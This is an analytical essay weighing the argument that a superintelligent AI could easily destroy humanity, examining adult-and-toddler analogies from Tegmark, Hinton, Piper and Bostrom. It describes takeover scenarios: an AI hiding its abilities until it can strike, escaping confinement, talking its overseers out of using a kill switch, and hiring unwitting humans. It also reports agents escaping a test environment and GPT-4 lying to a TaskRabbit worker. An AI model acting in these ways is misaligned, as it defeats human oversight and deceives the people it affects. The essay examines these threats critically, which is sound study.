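# The argument that a much more intelligent AI could easily destroy humanity, and the comparison with adults and toddlers

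## The argument and the terms it uses

Some people who warn about artificial intelligence argue that an AI far more intelligent than any human could easily destroy humanity if it had reason to. They often compare the gap between such an AI and humans to the gap between an adult and small children, who could not outwit or overpower a determined adult. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, makes the argument at greatest length, and the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is the argument's most famous advocate.

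In this debate, intelligence means the ability to reach goals by learning, reasoning and planning. Someone who finds their way across an unfamiliar city by studying a map is using intelligence, while someone who takes a taxi is mostly using money. People disagree about whether intelligence is one quantity or many separate skills. They also disagree about whether the program Stockfish, which beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, has a lot of intelligence or very little.

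A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. It would be better at virology than leading virologists and better at reading a negotiation than leading diplomats. Stockfish does not qualify because it only plays chess. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's long statement of its position, defines superintelligence more strongly as an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military and economic ones. That definition assumes too much, because if military superiority is part of what "superintelligence" means, a superintelligence wins wars by definition. The first definition leaves open whether being more intelligent makes an agent more powerful, which is what people disagree about.

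Power is the ability to bring about an outcome even when others resist. A landlord with a court order has power over a tenant who wants to stay, even if the tenant is cleverer. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that the weaker side loses whatever it does, as a rower would in a race against a speedboat. Diminishing returns to intelligence is the idea that each further gain in intelligence adds less to what an agent can achieve. Noughts and crosses is the extreme case, because anyone can learn never to lose, and even a genius can only draw against a player who has learned this.

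### The argument in four steps

1. An AI could exist that exceeds humans in intelligence about as far as an adult exceeds a toddler.
2. A gap that wide lets the more intelligent side get its way against any resistance.
3. Getting its way includes being able to kill everyone.
4. So such an AI, if it had reason to, would succeed easily.

Premise 1 is a forecast about technology, so its support has to come from computer science and the record of AI progress. The computer scientist Cal Newport denies it in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether one is possible, and that the labs' hope that models will improve themselves is a trope from the 1960s. Many AI researchers shared part of that doubt in a March 2025 survey described in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we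 do about them*. Of the 475 researchers surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, though they answered before the advances of 2026. Even if premise 1 is true, the argument still has to show that a more intelligent machine could easily destroy humanity.

Premise 2 is a general claim about conflict, and the word "any" makes it so strong that one good counterexample would refute it. The cleverer side has won many contests, but in many of them it was also bigger, richer or better armed. Supporting the premise would take either a set of cases in which the cleverer side won more or less by intelligence alone, or an account of how an agent that starts with only intelligence acquires the money, weapons and allies it lacks. A defender could instead make the weaker claim that an intelligence gap this wide would overcome any resistance humans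 are likely to put up, which is all the conclusion needs.

Premise 3 is a claim about the physical world, although it looks like a matter of definition. Killing eight billion people takes machines, materials, energy and time, so an AI that could win a contest with people might still be unable to kill them all. Similarly, a regime can hold the capital and every ministry and still fail to find the people hiding in the mountains. The premise therefore needs evidence about physical means, which a theory of intelligence won't supply.

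The conclusion follows from the premises except for the word "easily", because premises 1 to 3 establish, at most, that the AI would succeed. An army can take a fortified city but lose half its soldiers doing it. The difference matters because a difficult victory takes time and leaves traces that people can notice and respond to. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to think the attempt would be quick, require few resources, or go unnoticed until it was too late.

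### Whether it could and whether it would

All of this concerns the capability claim, that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it tried. The motive claim is that a superintelligence would have reason to do so. The capability claim is no evidence of whether the motive claim is true, just as a locksmith's ability to get into every house on the street is no evidence of whether the locksmith wants to.

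The best-known book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues for both claims. Its authors are Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. In a review for an online magazine, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper breaks their case into five premises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for three of them explicitly:

- A superintelligent AI would be able to destroy humanity if it wanted to.
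- Such an AI would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
- Every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

Piper finds two more that the book relies on and barely defends:

- Nobody can, in the near term, build a superintelligence without also giving it the power to form and pursue long-term goals.
- Waiting for more warning signs makes no sense, because plenty have already appeared.

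Only the first of the five is the capability claim. Piper accepts it outright, partly from a parent's experience of five-year-olds' schemes, but finishes the book still unsure whether developers could shape what an AI wants well enough to keep people alive. Piper thinks the most intelligent disagreement is about long-term goals. Most people imagine building a much better version of ChatGPT, which answers questions and has no plans of its own, rather than a hostile machine that they then outwit. Piper guesses that the labs will end up with systems that are superintelligent in some respects and fall well short in others. A reader can therefore accept the whole numbered argument and still think that the book has not proved the claim in its title.

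MIRI divides the danger in the same way. On motive, it argues that an AI with almost any goal could use more resources and more control, that humans might compete with it for both, and that it could kill them without hostility, as builders kill the crabgrass on a construction site. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's related point that an AI may derive subgoals (intermediate aims on the way to the goal people gave it) that lead it to want people gone.

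MIRI argues that a much more intelligent AI would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. Ten thousand weeks is about 192 years, so MIRI concludes that such an AI would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week. But the arithmetic accounts only for two hundred years of thinking, and thinking faster does not make a bacterial culture grow faster. MIRI partly concedes this, noting that a car that is a hundred times faster does not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. It replies that a good enough planner can replace most slow tests with careful design and simulation, as the designers of space probes do.

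The rest of MIRI's case is about strategy. The AI would conceal its abilities until it could strike decisively, and it could prepare many attempts at once, only one of which would have to work. MIRI expects it to gain a "decisive strategic advantage" very soon after its creation, mainly because it would out-invent its opponents. This version of the capability claim depends heavily on how much an agent can invent by thought alone and how much has to wait for experiments and manufacturing.

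One of MIRI's scenarios does not quite fit the phrase "if it tried", because the AI does not set out to kill anyone. It builds self-replicating machinery at an exponential pace, and the waste products and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within months. The scenario still needs the capability claim, since people would object and the AI would have to be able to continue anyway.

The capability claim also matters to people who find the motive claim far-fetched. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power a superintelligence would confer, and that many people mistakenly dismiss the risk because they find a "rogue" AI implausible. People can use a machine to pursue their own ambitions even if it has none. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts worry both about people turning powerful AI into a weapon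 and about people losing control of it.

### Takeover, collapse and extinction

"Destroy humanity" can mean at least three things. Takeover is the permanent loss of human control over the future, with or without mass death. People might live comfortably but never again be able to change an important decision. Collapse is the breakdown of the states, trade and technology that keep a large population alive. The survivors might rebuild, as people have after past empires fell. Extinction is the death of every human, so it has not happened if a few hundred people survive on a remote island and raise children there.

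An argument that an AI could cause one of these outcomes may fail for another. A takeover does not require killing anyone, but it has to survive every later attempt to undo it. Collapse might be the easiest to bring about, because cities depend on electricity and regular food deliveries. But it could also shut down the AI's own computers, which run on the same electricity unless the AI has arranged another supply. Extinction requires everyone to die, and a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would still leave about eighty million alive.

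The people issuing the warnings do not all have the same outcome in mind. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence built without better alignment, meaning better methods for getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. Christiano wrote that "most people could die" if that happened. Christiano thus firmly predicts takeover and considers mass death possible, but does not predict extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which quotes Christiano, also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, which could mean takeover, mass death or extinction.

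Surveys also group extinction with other severe outcomes. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on human extinction "or similarly severe outcomes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). That answer doesn't show how much of the 5% is for extinction alone.

### Who makes the argument now

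Hinton, who has his own comparison with small children, continued his warnings in autumn 2026. He addressed a briefing for US senators in September, and in November he told Channel 4 News that developers were creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). His estimates of the risk vary too much to rely on any one of them. MIRI quotes him giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years, and also, in April 2024, putting the "existential threat" above 50%. Axios reports a figure of 10% to 20%.

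The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger's personal estimate was a more than 10% chance that future AI systems would kill all humans within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both posts. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", according to GDN Online.

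Others had said much the same for years, but Coxon's warning drew over 150 million views in two days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggests three reasons. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment that summer and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of an AI out of control. Many people were already uneasy about data centres and jobs. A senior insider also publicly agreed with Coxon almost at once.

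The two posts are weak evidence for the capability claim. They show what some well-informed people believe, and those people have seen models that the public has not. Critics suspected hype ahead of Anthropic's share offering, but that charge doesn't fit Coxon well, since he gave up his shares when he left. Forlini complains, fairly, that Coxon offered no specifics, and Hubinger did not explain how an AI would kill everyone. The closest either came to an argument is Coxon's claim, quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that the coming systems will "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". Hacking and science are things a mind can be good at, but acquiring power and resources means getting them from people who may not want to hand them over. The argument needs premise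 2 to connect the two, and Coxon doesn't supply it.

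## Versions of the adult-and-child comparison

People who warn about AI often support premise 2, the step from intelligence to power, by comparing humans to small children. Almost everyone has seen an adult outwit a child, so the comparison needs little explanation. But writers tell it differently and draw different conclusions from it. The adult is a prisoner in one version and a parent in another, and one famous version has no adult.

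### Escaping from a cell

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) asks the reader to imagine that a mysterious disease has killed everyone else over the age of five. A group of kindergartners has locked the reader, the last adult, in a prison cell and given them the task of helping humanity flourish.

The adult shares the children's goal, but the cell makes it hard to help. The children need to learn how to plant food, and the quickest way to teach them would be to go outside and show them. They won't let the adult out, because the adult might overpower them and not come back. The adult can't write them a to-do list without first teaching them to read. The children also won't bring power tools into the cell for a lesson, because they don't understand the tools well enough to be sure the adult couldn't use them to escape. Tegmark bets that anyone in this position would try to break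 out, including someone who wished the children well.

Tegmark uses the story to explain the behaviour of Prometheus, a fictional superintelligent AI in the same book. A team called the Omegas built Prometheus and keeps it confined. Tegmark supposes they gave it the goal of helping humanity flourish as fast as possible. Prometheus would reach that goal sooner without their supervision, so it has a reason to escape even if it has no feelings about being locked up. This part of the comparison supports the motive claim by showing how an AI could resist its makers while pursuing a goal that they chose and still approve of.

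Tegmark then addresses capability by describing how the adult might escape. The adult might force the door, especially if five-year-olds had built the cell. They might persuade a guard that letting them out would be better for everyone. Or they might ask for a fishing rod to teach the children to fish, and use it to lift the keys from a sleeping guard. The jailers have not anticipated any of these methods. Tegmark concludes that a confined superintelligence "may well" outwit its human jailers in a way that nobody can currently imagine.

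Tegmark's remark about who built the cell matters because the builder's ability affects how well the cell holds. If adults built the prison before the disease, its bars might hold the last adult for years, and the adult would have to wait for a guard to fall asleep in the wrong place. With AI, the less intelligent side has to build the cell, so a flimsy cell built by children is probably the better comparison. Still, some barriers are simple enough for anyone to get right, such as a heavy bolt, which holds a door shut even if a child slid it across.

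The children's caution is also reasonable, since the adult does intend to escape, but it means they miss the farming lesson. A prisoner kept away from everything useful is safe but can't help much, so the jailers always have a reason to relax the rules. AI companies have already relaxed theirs much further than the kindergartners do. Piper notes in a review in The Argument that companies have built AI agents that run vending machines and social media accounts, and that people all over the world copy what an AI has written and run it unsupervised on their own computers. In an up-to-date version of the story, the adult would work in the garden for most of the day. Escape seems to be the best-supported part of the comparison, because the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment were not superintelligent.

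The story is much less alarming after the escape. The adult takes charge and teaches the children to farm. The children have lost control of their future, which counts as a takeover if they never get it back, but they are alive and better fed. If they all died, the adult would have failed at the task.

### Persuading the people in charge

In Hinton's version, the children have the power and give it away, and nobody is locked up. He told it to the broadcaster Andrew Marr in a January 2025 LBC interview, *‘Godfather of AI’ predicts it will take over the world*. He said that it "wouldn't be very difficult" to persuade a group of three-year-olds to cede power, because an adult would only have to promise them "free candy for a week". Heren quotes the remark in full in *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*.

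The bribe works because the children care a great deal about the sweets and don't understand what they are giving up. In return for a week of sweets, the adult gets power that might last for years. The adult could hand out all the sweets as promised and still come out far ahead. An AI could likewise offer people cures, money or an easier life, deliver all of it, and end up in control. Checking whether the AI tells the truth wouldn't protect people from such a bargain, because they would misjudge the value of what they gave up.

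Talking to Marr about control, Hinton said that people would like AIs to remain tools even when they are cleverer than their users, and asked how many examples Marr knew of a much less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He was arguing that humans would lose control, and perhaps hand it over willingly. He doesn't mention killing in the comparison, in which the three-year-olds lose their power and get a lot of sweets.

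On 12 August 2025, Hinton used another version at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. According to Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*, he asked the audience to imagine being in charge of a playground of three-year-olds "and you worked for them". The next sentence of the quotation is muddled because he describes "them" getting around "you" if "they" were smarter, which, read literally, makes the toddlers the smarter ones. Hinton presumably meant that the adult would get around the children, or had already switched to talking about AIs.

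The playground version adds that the adult works for the children. Hinton was criticising technology companies that hope to keep humans "dominant" and AI systems "submissive", as Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*. He thought that much smarter systems would find many ways around this. The right to give orders is little use to someone who can't tell whether they have been obeyed. A three-year-old employer could order an adult to share out the biscuits equally, but a child who can't count past five has to take the adult's word for the result. Hinton proposes giving AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby, as Rogelberg (2025) describes in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*. This would change the AI's goals but not its advantage in intelligence.

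Hinton seems to have mentioned sweets in Las Vegas as well, but the reports paraphrase him and disagree on how much an adult could get from a child by offering them. In Egan's version, AI systems could control humans as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old. Shibu (2025) makes the much weaker claim that the adult could get the child to complete a task. A parent can get a child to put on shoes by promising a treat, but the child is no less free afterwards. An AI that could get people to do tasks in return for rewards would have roughly the power of an employer with money to spend. To support the claim that AI could take over, the comparison needs the January version, in which the children give up power itself.

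Some evidence suggests that AI can persuade people without being superintelligent. Piper, writing in 2025 about systems she called "not very smart", says that some AI agents had talked people into giving them a great deal of money, and that chatbots had convinced some users that they had made breakthroughs in physics or that someone was stalking them. Hinton's conclusion, however, depends on AI persuading the people who hold power. These cases don't show that it could, because persuading a particular general or minister is harder than finding the most persuadable person among millions of users.

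### Defeating a plan

Piper draws on life with a five-year-old to explain why the children fail, which Tegmark and Hinton say little about. In The Argument, she says that many human plans to imprison or deceive a superintelligent AI read like a crowd of five-year-olds trying to stage a cookie raid. She says the children fail because they don't know what it would take for their plan to work.

One of Piper's examples is a child who wants to eat ice cream unattended and decides to trap a parent in a room. She gives only the outline, but the details might go like this:

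1. The child shuts the bedroom door with the parent inside and pushes a chair against it.
2. For the trap to work, the chair has to hold against an adult's weight, the parent must have no other way out, and nobody can come to help when the parent shouts or picks up a phone.
3. The child has thought only about the door, because a closed door with something heavy behind it is what stops a small child. The plan passes every test that the child can think of, so it seems finished.
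4. The parent leans on the door and walks out.

The parent doesn't need to do anything clever at the last step. Piper says that defeating such a plan is usually "super easy", because the child never realised what trapping an adult involves. Thinking harder wouldn't help the child much, because a five-year-old lacks knowledge about adults, furniture and telephones, and may have no experience that suggests this knowledge is missing. The child's confidence doesn't show that the plan will work, since a flawed plan feels just like a sound one to someone who can't see the flaw.

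The same thing happens when children try to hide what they have done. Piper describes a parent who finds a pool of superglue on the floor, superglue all over a five-year-old's hands, and no superglue in the garage where it belongs. The child is astounded that the parent can work out what happened without having seen it. A more careful child might wash their hands, but would have to know that the empty place on the garage shelf was also evidence. Children also lie to one parent about what the other said, without realising that parents can text each other. Piper argues more generally that someone with little experience can hardly guess which clues will give them away to someone with a lot.

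A moderate difference in knowledge can make a huge difference to how often complicated plans work. Suppose a plan has ten requirements and fails if the planner overlooks any of them, and that overlooking one doesn't affect the chance of overlooking another. A planner who thinks of each requirement 90% of the time will think of all ten about 35% of the time. A planner who thinks of each one half the time will think of all ten about once in a thousand attempts. The gap is much smaller for simple plans. With only one requirement, the two planners would succeed 90% and 50% of the time.

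Piper applies this to the best containment plan she can imagine, in which brilliant security experts keep a superintelligence on a single server. They can cut its power, they monitor its few communication channels, and they add dozens of other safeguards. They will have checked the plan against every kind of escape they know about. But if the AI is to them as a parent is to a five-year-old, it will know about others, and the experts cannot tell how many they have missed.

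She also doubts that people would follow a perfect plan if they had one. She points out that the United States couldn't even prevent the sale of its own valuable computer chips to China, its main rival, and that a kindergarten class with a brilliant plan to distract Mom would still bungle it. This is a fair worry, but human carelessness makes containment less likely to work against an AI of any ability, just as careless jailers lose ordinary prisoners. It therefore doesn't show that a large gap in intelligence decides the outcome.

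Piper allows the children one advantage, the ability to exploit a parent's inattention. This may not help humans much against an AI, which would probably be distracted less often than a parent because it doesn't get tired and can run many copies of itself.

The bigger limitation is that Piper's mechanism explains why plans against a much better planner fail, but not why the better planner's own plans would succeed. An AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to carry out a plan of its own. Some of its requirements would concern factories, supplies and the behaviour of strangers, and the AI could overlook one of them just as the child overlooked the telephone. Greater intelligence would surely help it overlook fewer, and MIRI would add that it could prepare several attempts at once, but it could still fail.

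Piper states her exact claim in a footnote, where she says the gap in planning ability is enough to leave a four-year-old unable to "thwart, deceive, or imprison" a parent. She prefers this comparison to the one with animals in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, partly because it sets one parent against one child. Comparing all of humanity with another species raises the questions of whether there would be one superintelligence or many and, if many, whether they would cooperate.

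The parent in Piper's version is also in charge from the beginning, whereas Tegmark's prisoner and Hinton's employee have to get power from the children who hold it. Humans are in charge of AI today, so her version leaves out the stage when the AI gains control. It explains why people would have trouble stopping a superintelligence or taking control back from one.

### Playing with a bomb

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares humans to children, but he compares AI to a bomb they are playing with. The children are far too immature to handle something so powerful. A sensible child would put the bomb down gently and fetch an adult, but there is no adult, and any one of the many children could set it off.

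Bostrom compares humanity to children playing with a bomb to argue that it isn't ready for superintelligence and should be much more careful. This version is about how people behave around something dangerous that they don't understand. It can't show that intelligence brings power, because a bomb has no plans and is less intelligent than the children. Because the bomb has many triggers, the children also have a coordination problem, and even the most cautious child is no safer if another one sets it off to see what happens. That fits the race between AI companies better than any of the versions with an adult.

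Bostrom's version is also the only one in which the children's lives are plainly at stake. But the comparison assumes the danger, because everybody knows that bombs kill people. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence could destroy humanity will doubt that it is much like a bomb, and the comparison gives them no reason to change their mind.

### Whether any version is about killing

None of the adults in these stories kills a child or considers it. A search found no published version in which a carer could easily kill the children in their care, though one may exist. Piper's comes closest, because it appears under a heading that says a superintelligence could "probably kill us". However, her examples are about glue and ice cream, and the mass death in that part of her review comes from a fictional scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Reading the comparison to mean that an AI could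 kill humanity as easily as an adult could kill a group of toddlers therefore extends what these writers said.

A natural extension is to join the versions into one story, in which the adult gets out of the cell, talks the children into giving up their power, and sees through every attempt to take it back. By then the adult controls the food and the doors, and could kill the children. The earlier steps depend on planning and persuasion, but killing the children depends on things like physical strength and control of the food supply, so an adult of ordinary intelligence could do it. The story may therefore be true of adults and toddlers without being evidence that intelligence is the reason the adult could kill the children.

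The extension also needs an adult with a different motive. Tegmark's adult wants the children to flourish, and Piper's wants them to leave the superglue alone. Hinton's wants power, but Hinton doesn't say what the adult plans to do with the children after getting it. The table lists what each version contains.

| Version | Who holds whom | What the adult wants | Which ability does the work | What it implies about AI |
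|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark: the prison cell (2017) | Children hold the adult prisoner | To help the children flourish, faster than they allow | Finding an escape that the jailers did not foresee | A confined AI would try to escape, even with a good goal, and would probably succeed |
| Hinton: free sweets (January 2025) | Children have power over the adult | Power | Persuasion | People could hand over control willingly |
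| Hinton: the playground (August 2025) | Children employ the adult | To get around the children's orders | Outsmarting an employer | Keeping AI submissive will not work |
| Piper: the cookie raid (2025) | The parent is in charge, and the children try to trap or deceive the parent | To keep order at home | Knowing what the children's plan would need in order to work | Human plans to contain, trick or stop a superintelligence would fail |
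| Bostrom: the bomb (2014) | Children hold a bomb | There is no adult | None, since the danger is the children's immaturity | Humanity is not ready to build superintelligence |

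## What gives adults their power over small children

An argument from analogy works when the cause of the result in the familiar case is also present in the new one. Suppose someone's tomatoes ripen well against a south-facing wall, and their neighbour expects the same from another south-facing wall. Sunlight ripens tomatoes, so the prediction is good if the second wall gets as much sun, even if the two gardens look nothing alike. It fails if a block of flats shades the second wall. The comparison with toddlers likewise supports premise 2 only if intelligence is what lets adults get their way, because greater intelligence is the only advantage a superintelligence has by definition.

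Adults have many other advantages over toddlers:

- **Size and strength.** An adult can carry a screaming toddler out of a shop without any plan at all.
- **Experience.** An adult has dealt with fevers, locked doors and liars before. A toddler hasn't, and wouldn't have even if it were a genius.
- **Control of food, money and doors.** The toddler eats when somebody opens the fridge.
- **The backing of other adults.** If a toddler runs away, a stranger will probably bring it back.
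- **A world built by adults.** Door handles are at adult height, and the instructions on a medicine bottle are no use to someone who can't read.

Adults nearly always have these advantages together, so everyday life doesn't show which matters most. In a thought experiment, we can change one advantage at a time. Thought experiments are weak evidence because they show what people find plausible rather than what would happen, but the comparison with toddlers is itself a thought experiment.

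### Without strength or supplies

Tegmark's prison cell already takes away several of the adult's advantages. The children control the door and the food, and no other adults are alive to help. The adult still seems likely to get out, which supports premise 2. However, the adult would need working arms to force the door or hook the guard's keys.

A harder case is an adult who can't get out of bed and relies on a few five-year-olds to bring food and water from the kitchen, with no telephone and nobody else for miles. The adult can only talk, but talking would probably achieve a lot, and within a couple of weeks the adult might be running the household. The children would have reasons to keep visiting, because the adult knows which tins contain food and how long the supplies will last, and can tell stories.

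But the adult would be in constant danger. If the children got distracted and forgot about the bedroom for several days, the adult could die of thirst, with no one there to persuade. So intelligence gives the adult great influence but doesn't determine the outcome. Some of that influence isn't due to intelligence. Five-year-olds have spent their lives among adults who could pick them up, and they may keep obeying an adult who no longer can.

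An AI that relied on people for electricity would be less fragile than this adult, because someone could restart it from a saved copy after a power cut. But people know that computers need electricity and might cut the power on purpose, whereas the five-year-olds would probably never think of starving the adult into submission.

Hinton believes that talking would be enough. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Zhao (2025) asked him which safeguards seemed credible, and he dismissed the idea of a kill switch. He said that a much smarter AI would persuade the person in charge of the switch not to use it, by explaining that the electricity would stop working and the world would starve. That would be a powerful argument if the AI were running the power grid, but otherwise the person could check and find that the lights stay on without it. Hinton's AI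 is therefore persuasive partly because it already controls something people need.

He also gave the example of Donald Trump, who didn't go to the Capitol himself on 6 January 2021 but persuaded other people to go. Trump was president at the time and had millions of devoted supporters. A stranger who made the same speech in a park would not have had the same effect. Talk can move people to act, but how far it moves them depends on the speaker's standing, which an AI would have to acquire somehow.

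### One adult and ten thousand children

A healthy adult facing ten thousand three-year-olds spread across a town could outwit any one of them, but talking to each child for one minute would take about a week without sleep. The adult couldn't guard every kitchen, and would fare badly if a few hundred children attacked at once.

The three-year-olds probably wouldn't attack, because they can't organise anything on that scale. The adult could lock up most of the food and wait for the children to ask for it. The adult would probably end up in charge, but mainly because the children can't cooperate and need to eat. Intelligence does matter here, because a lack of it is part of why the children can't cooperate. But it matters through a particular weakness of toddlers, so a defender of the argument has to show that adult humans would have a similar weakness when they face an AI.

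Ruling the town would also be much easier than reaching every child in it, because the adult couldn't find out by thinking harder that one of them was asleep in a coal shed.

An AI might not be outnumbered in this way, because it could run many copies of itself. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) suggests thinking of a server farm as having an Einstein on every blade (each slim computer in its racks) rather than as one colossal Einstein. Whenever one Einstein learned something, the rest could learn it almost at once. If the town had thousands of adults who agreed about everything, they could manage the children as adults do in an ordinary nursery. But the adults would then have an advantage in numbers as well as intelligence, and an AI's numbers depend on how much hardware and electricity it can get.

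### A gifted child among dull adults

A six-year-old who reasoned better than every adult in the village would win arguments but still have to go to bed at eight o'clock. The parents own the house and can carry the child upstairs, and the neighbours would take their side. If intelligence were what gives adults their power, this child would have power over them, so intelligence doesn't decide who has power in this case.

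A defender can reply that the gap is too small. In the comments under Piper's review in The Argument, one reader argues that humans differ so little in intelligence that other factors can dominate, and that its importance becomes obvious only across large gaps. Another answers that being a better planner isn't the same as getting your way, and that some gaps make a big difference while others just as large don't. The second reader therefore wants a specific argument about humans and superintelligence rather than a general statement about intelligence, and that seems right. The first reader may be correct that a large enough gap overcomes everything else, but the example of a gifted child can't show this, and neither can the example of a toddler, who is also at a disadvantage in every other way.

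The gifted child also lacks experience. A child who had a forty-year-old's memories as well could do much better, especially today. MIRI points out that in a modern economy nobody needs a body to trade shares, hire freelancers or rent computers over the internet. A child with a laptop and an adult's knowledge of business might well become rich before growing up, but it would take years, and the child would depend on banks and courts that adults run.

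An AI could plausibly gain the advantage in experience quickly. MIRI gives the example of an old doctor who has seen twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years. That is 100,000 visits, roughly the number of people who deal with Britain's National Health Service in 3.6 hours. On this arithmetic, an AI trained on a year of the service's data would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of medical experience. The figure is generous, because records leave out much of what a doctor notices, and reading about a treatment doesn't allow anyone to try a different one. But even a hundredth of it would be five hundred years, more than any human doctor has.

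### Two arguments about cats

The reader who wanted a more specific argument also gave a counterexample from home. The reader is much smarter than their five-year-old daughter, who can't trick them. She is much smarter than the family's cats, but she doesn't have the same power over them that the reader has over her. The reader concludes that a superintelligence might be to humans what a toddler is to cats, rather than what a parent is to a toddler.

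A five-year-old struggles to control a cat, despite being more intelligent. The cat is faster, has claws, and can climb out of the child's reach. It also doesn't understand promises and wants very little that the child can provide. Intelligence alone therefore doesn't decide the outcome. The parents have much more success, partly because they know more about cats and partly because they provide its food.

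*AGI Analogies* replies with the example of a laser pointer. A person can use one to make a cat chase a dot around the carpet, even if the cat has resolved to stay put. No cat would think of moving another cat that way, so it would look like magic to a cat that was watching. An AI as far above people in intelligence as people are above cats might find a similar way to make people act against their own decisions.

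The laser pointer example illustrates well how the weaker side can be beaten by something it couldn't have imagined. But generations of physicists and engineers invented the laser pointer, a factory made it, and a shop sold it to the cat's owner for a few pounds. A lone adult on an island with a cat would have no laser pointer, however clever they were. The example is therefore better evidence for the power of a technological civilisation over a cat than for the power of a single mind. An AI would have to either do the work of that civilisation itself or use what humans have already made.

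In the talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into its carrier. Hawking was brilliant but severely paralysed. Cegłowski argues that if the cat resisted, Hawking could have done nothing about it, even if he had devoted his career to feline behaviour instead of physics. Cegłowski expects readers to object that Hawking's disability makes the example unfair, and answers that an AI would also start without a body. It would run on a server and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted.

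Cegłowski then gives the job to Einstein, whom he describes as burly and muscular. If the cat refused, Einstein would have to grab it, relying on his strength rather than his knowledge of relativity. Hawking fails despite his intelligence because he lacks that strength.

MIRI replies that Hawking could have asked someone to help. An AI that needed a cat in a carrier could likewise hire a person through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. MIRI adds that force isn't necessary if there is time to train the cat with rewards, and that humans are easier to influence than cats because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. Piper makes a similar point about human helpers in a reply to readers in The Argument, saying that an AI could probably "effect massive change in the world by paying and persuading humans".

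As a small real example, another of Piper's readers mentions that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got past a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs) by asking a TaskRabbit worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said it was a person with poor eyesight. So a model far short of superintelligence misled the worker about whom they were helping.

The reply refutes Cegłowski's claim that nothing could be done about the cat. But Hawking's helper has no reason to side with the cat, whereas an AI that wanted to destroy humanity would be recruiting helpers from among its victims. Many people would solve a puzzle for a stranger, and some would do worse things for money, but the AI would have to keep them from understanding what their work was for. That gets harder as the jobs become larger and stranger. Hawking is thus a poor example of intelligence without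 power, because he lived among people who were willing to help him, while the cat had no one to help it.

Cegłowski also doubts that a vastly more intelligent AI could think like a human, since people can't think like cats. This argument is less convincing than it was in 2016. People have no writing by cats to learn from, but today's AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and fear.

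### How much of the comparison survives

Across these cases, the more intelligent side does well when it can communicate with the other side, has something the other side wants, and has time. The adult in the cell and the adult in bed meet all three conditions, while the five-year-old with the cat meets almost none. A superintelligence that talks to millions of people and can offer them useful work would easily meet all three, so the comparison gives some support to the idea that it could gain influence and escape weak confinement.

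The comparison gives much less support to the word "any" in premise 2, because the gifted child doesn't overcome the parents' resistance and the bedridden adult dies if the children lose interest. It gives even less support to the word "easily". When an adult easily gets the better of a toddler, it is usually because the adult is strong enough to lift the child or tall enough to keep the biscuits out of reach.

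People may give an AI those advantages, though, so it wouldn't have to gain all of them by outsmarting people. They might put it in charge of warehouses, payments, power stations or the locks on buildings because it does the job well and cheaply. The adult in Tegmark's cell wouldn't need to escape if the children had handed over the keys so that somebody sensible could look after them.

This makes the capability claim more plausible and the argument from intelligence less important. An AI of roughly human ability that controlled the food supply could also do terrible harm. Greater intelligence would help it be trusted with the food supply and avoid being caught before it acted. But if the danger depends on how much control people hand over, they can reduce it by handing over less, which toddlers can't do.

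### Why adults don't harm toddlers

Almost any adult could kill a toddler, but nearly all adults protect them. Parents get up at night to feed them, and strangers pull them back from the road. So even if the comparison supports the claim that a much more intelligent AI could easily destroy humanity, it doesn't show whether the AI would want to.

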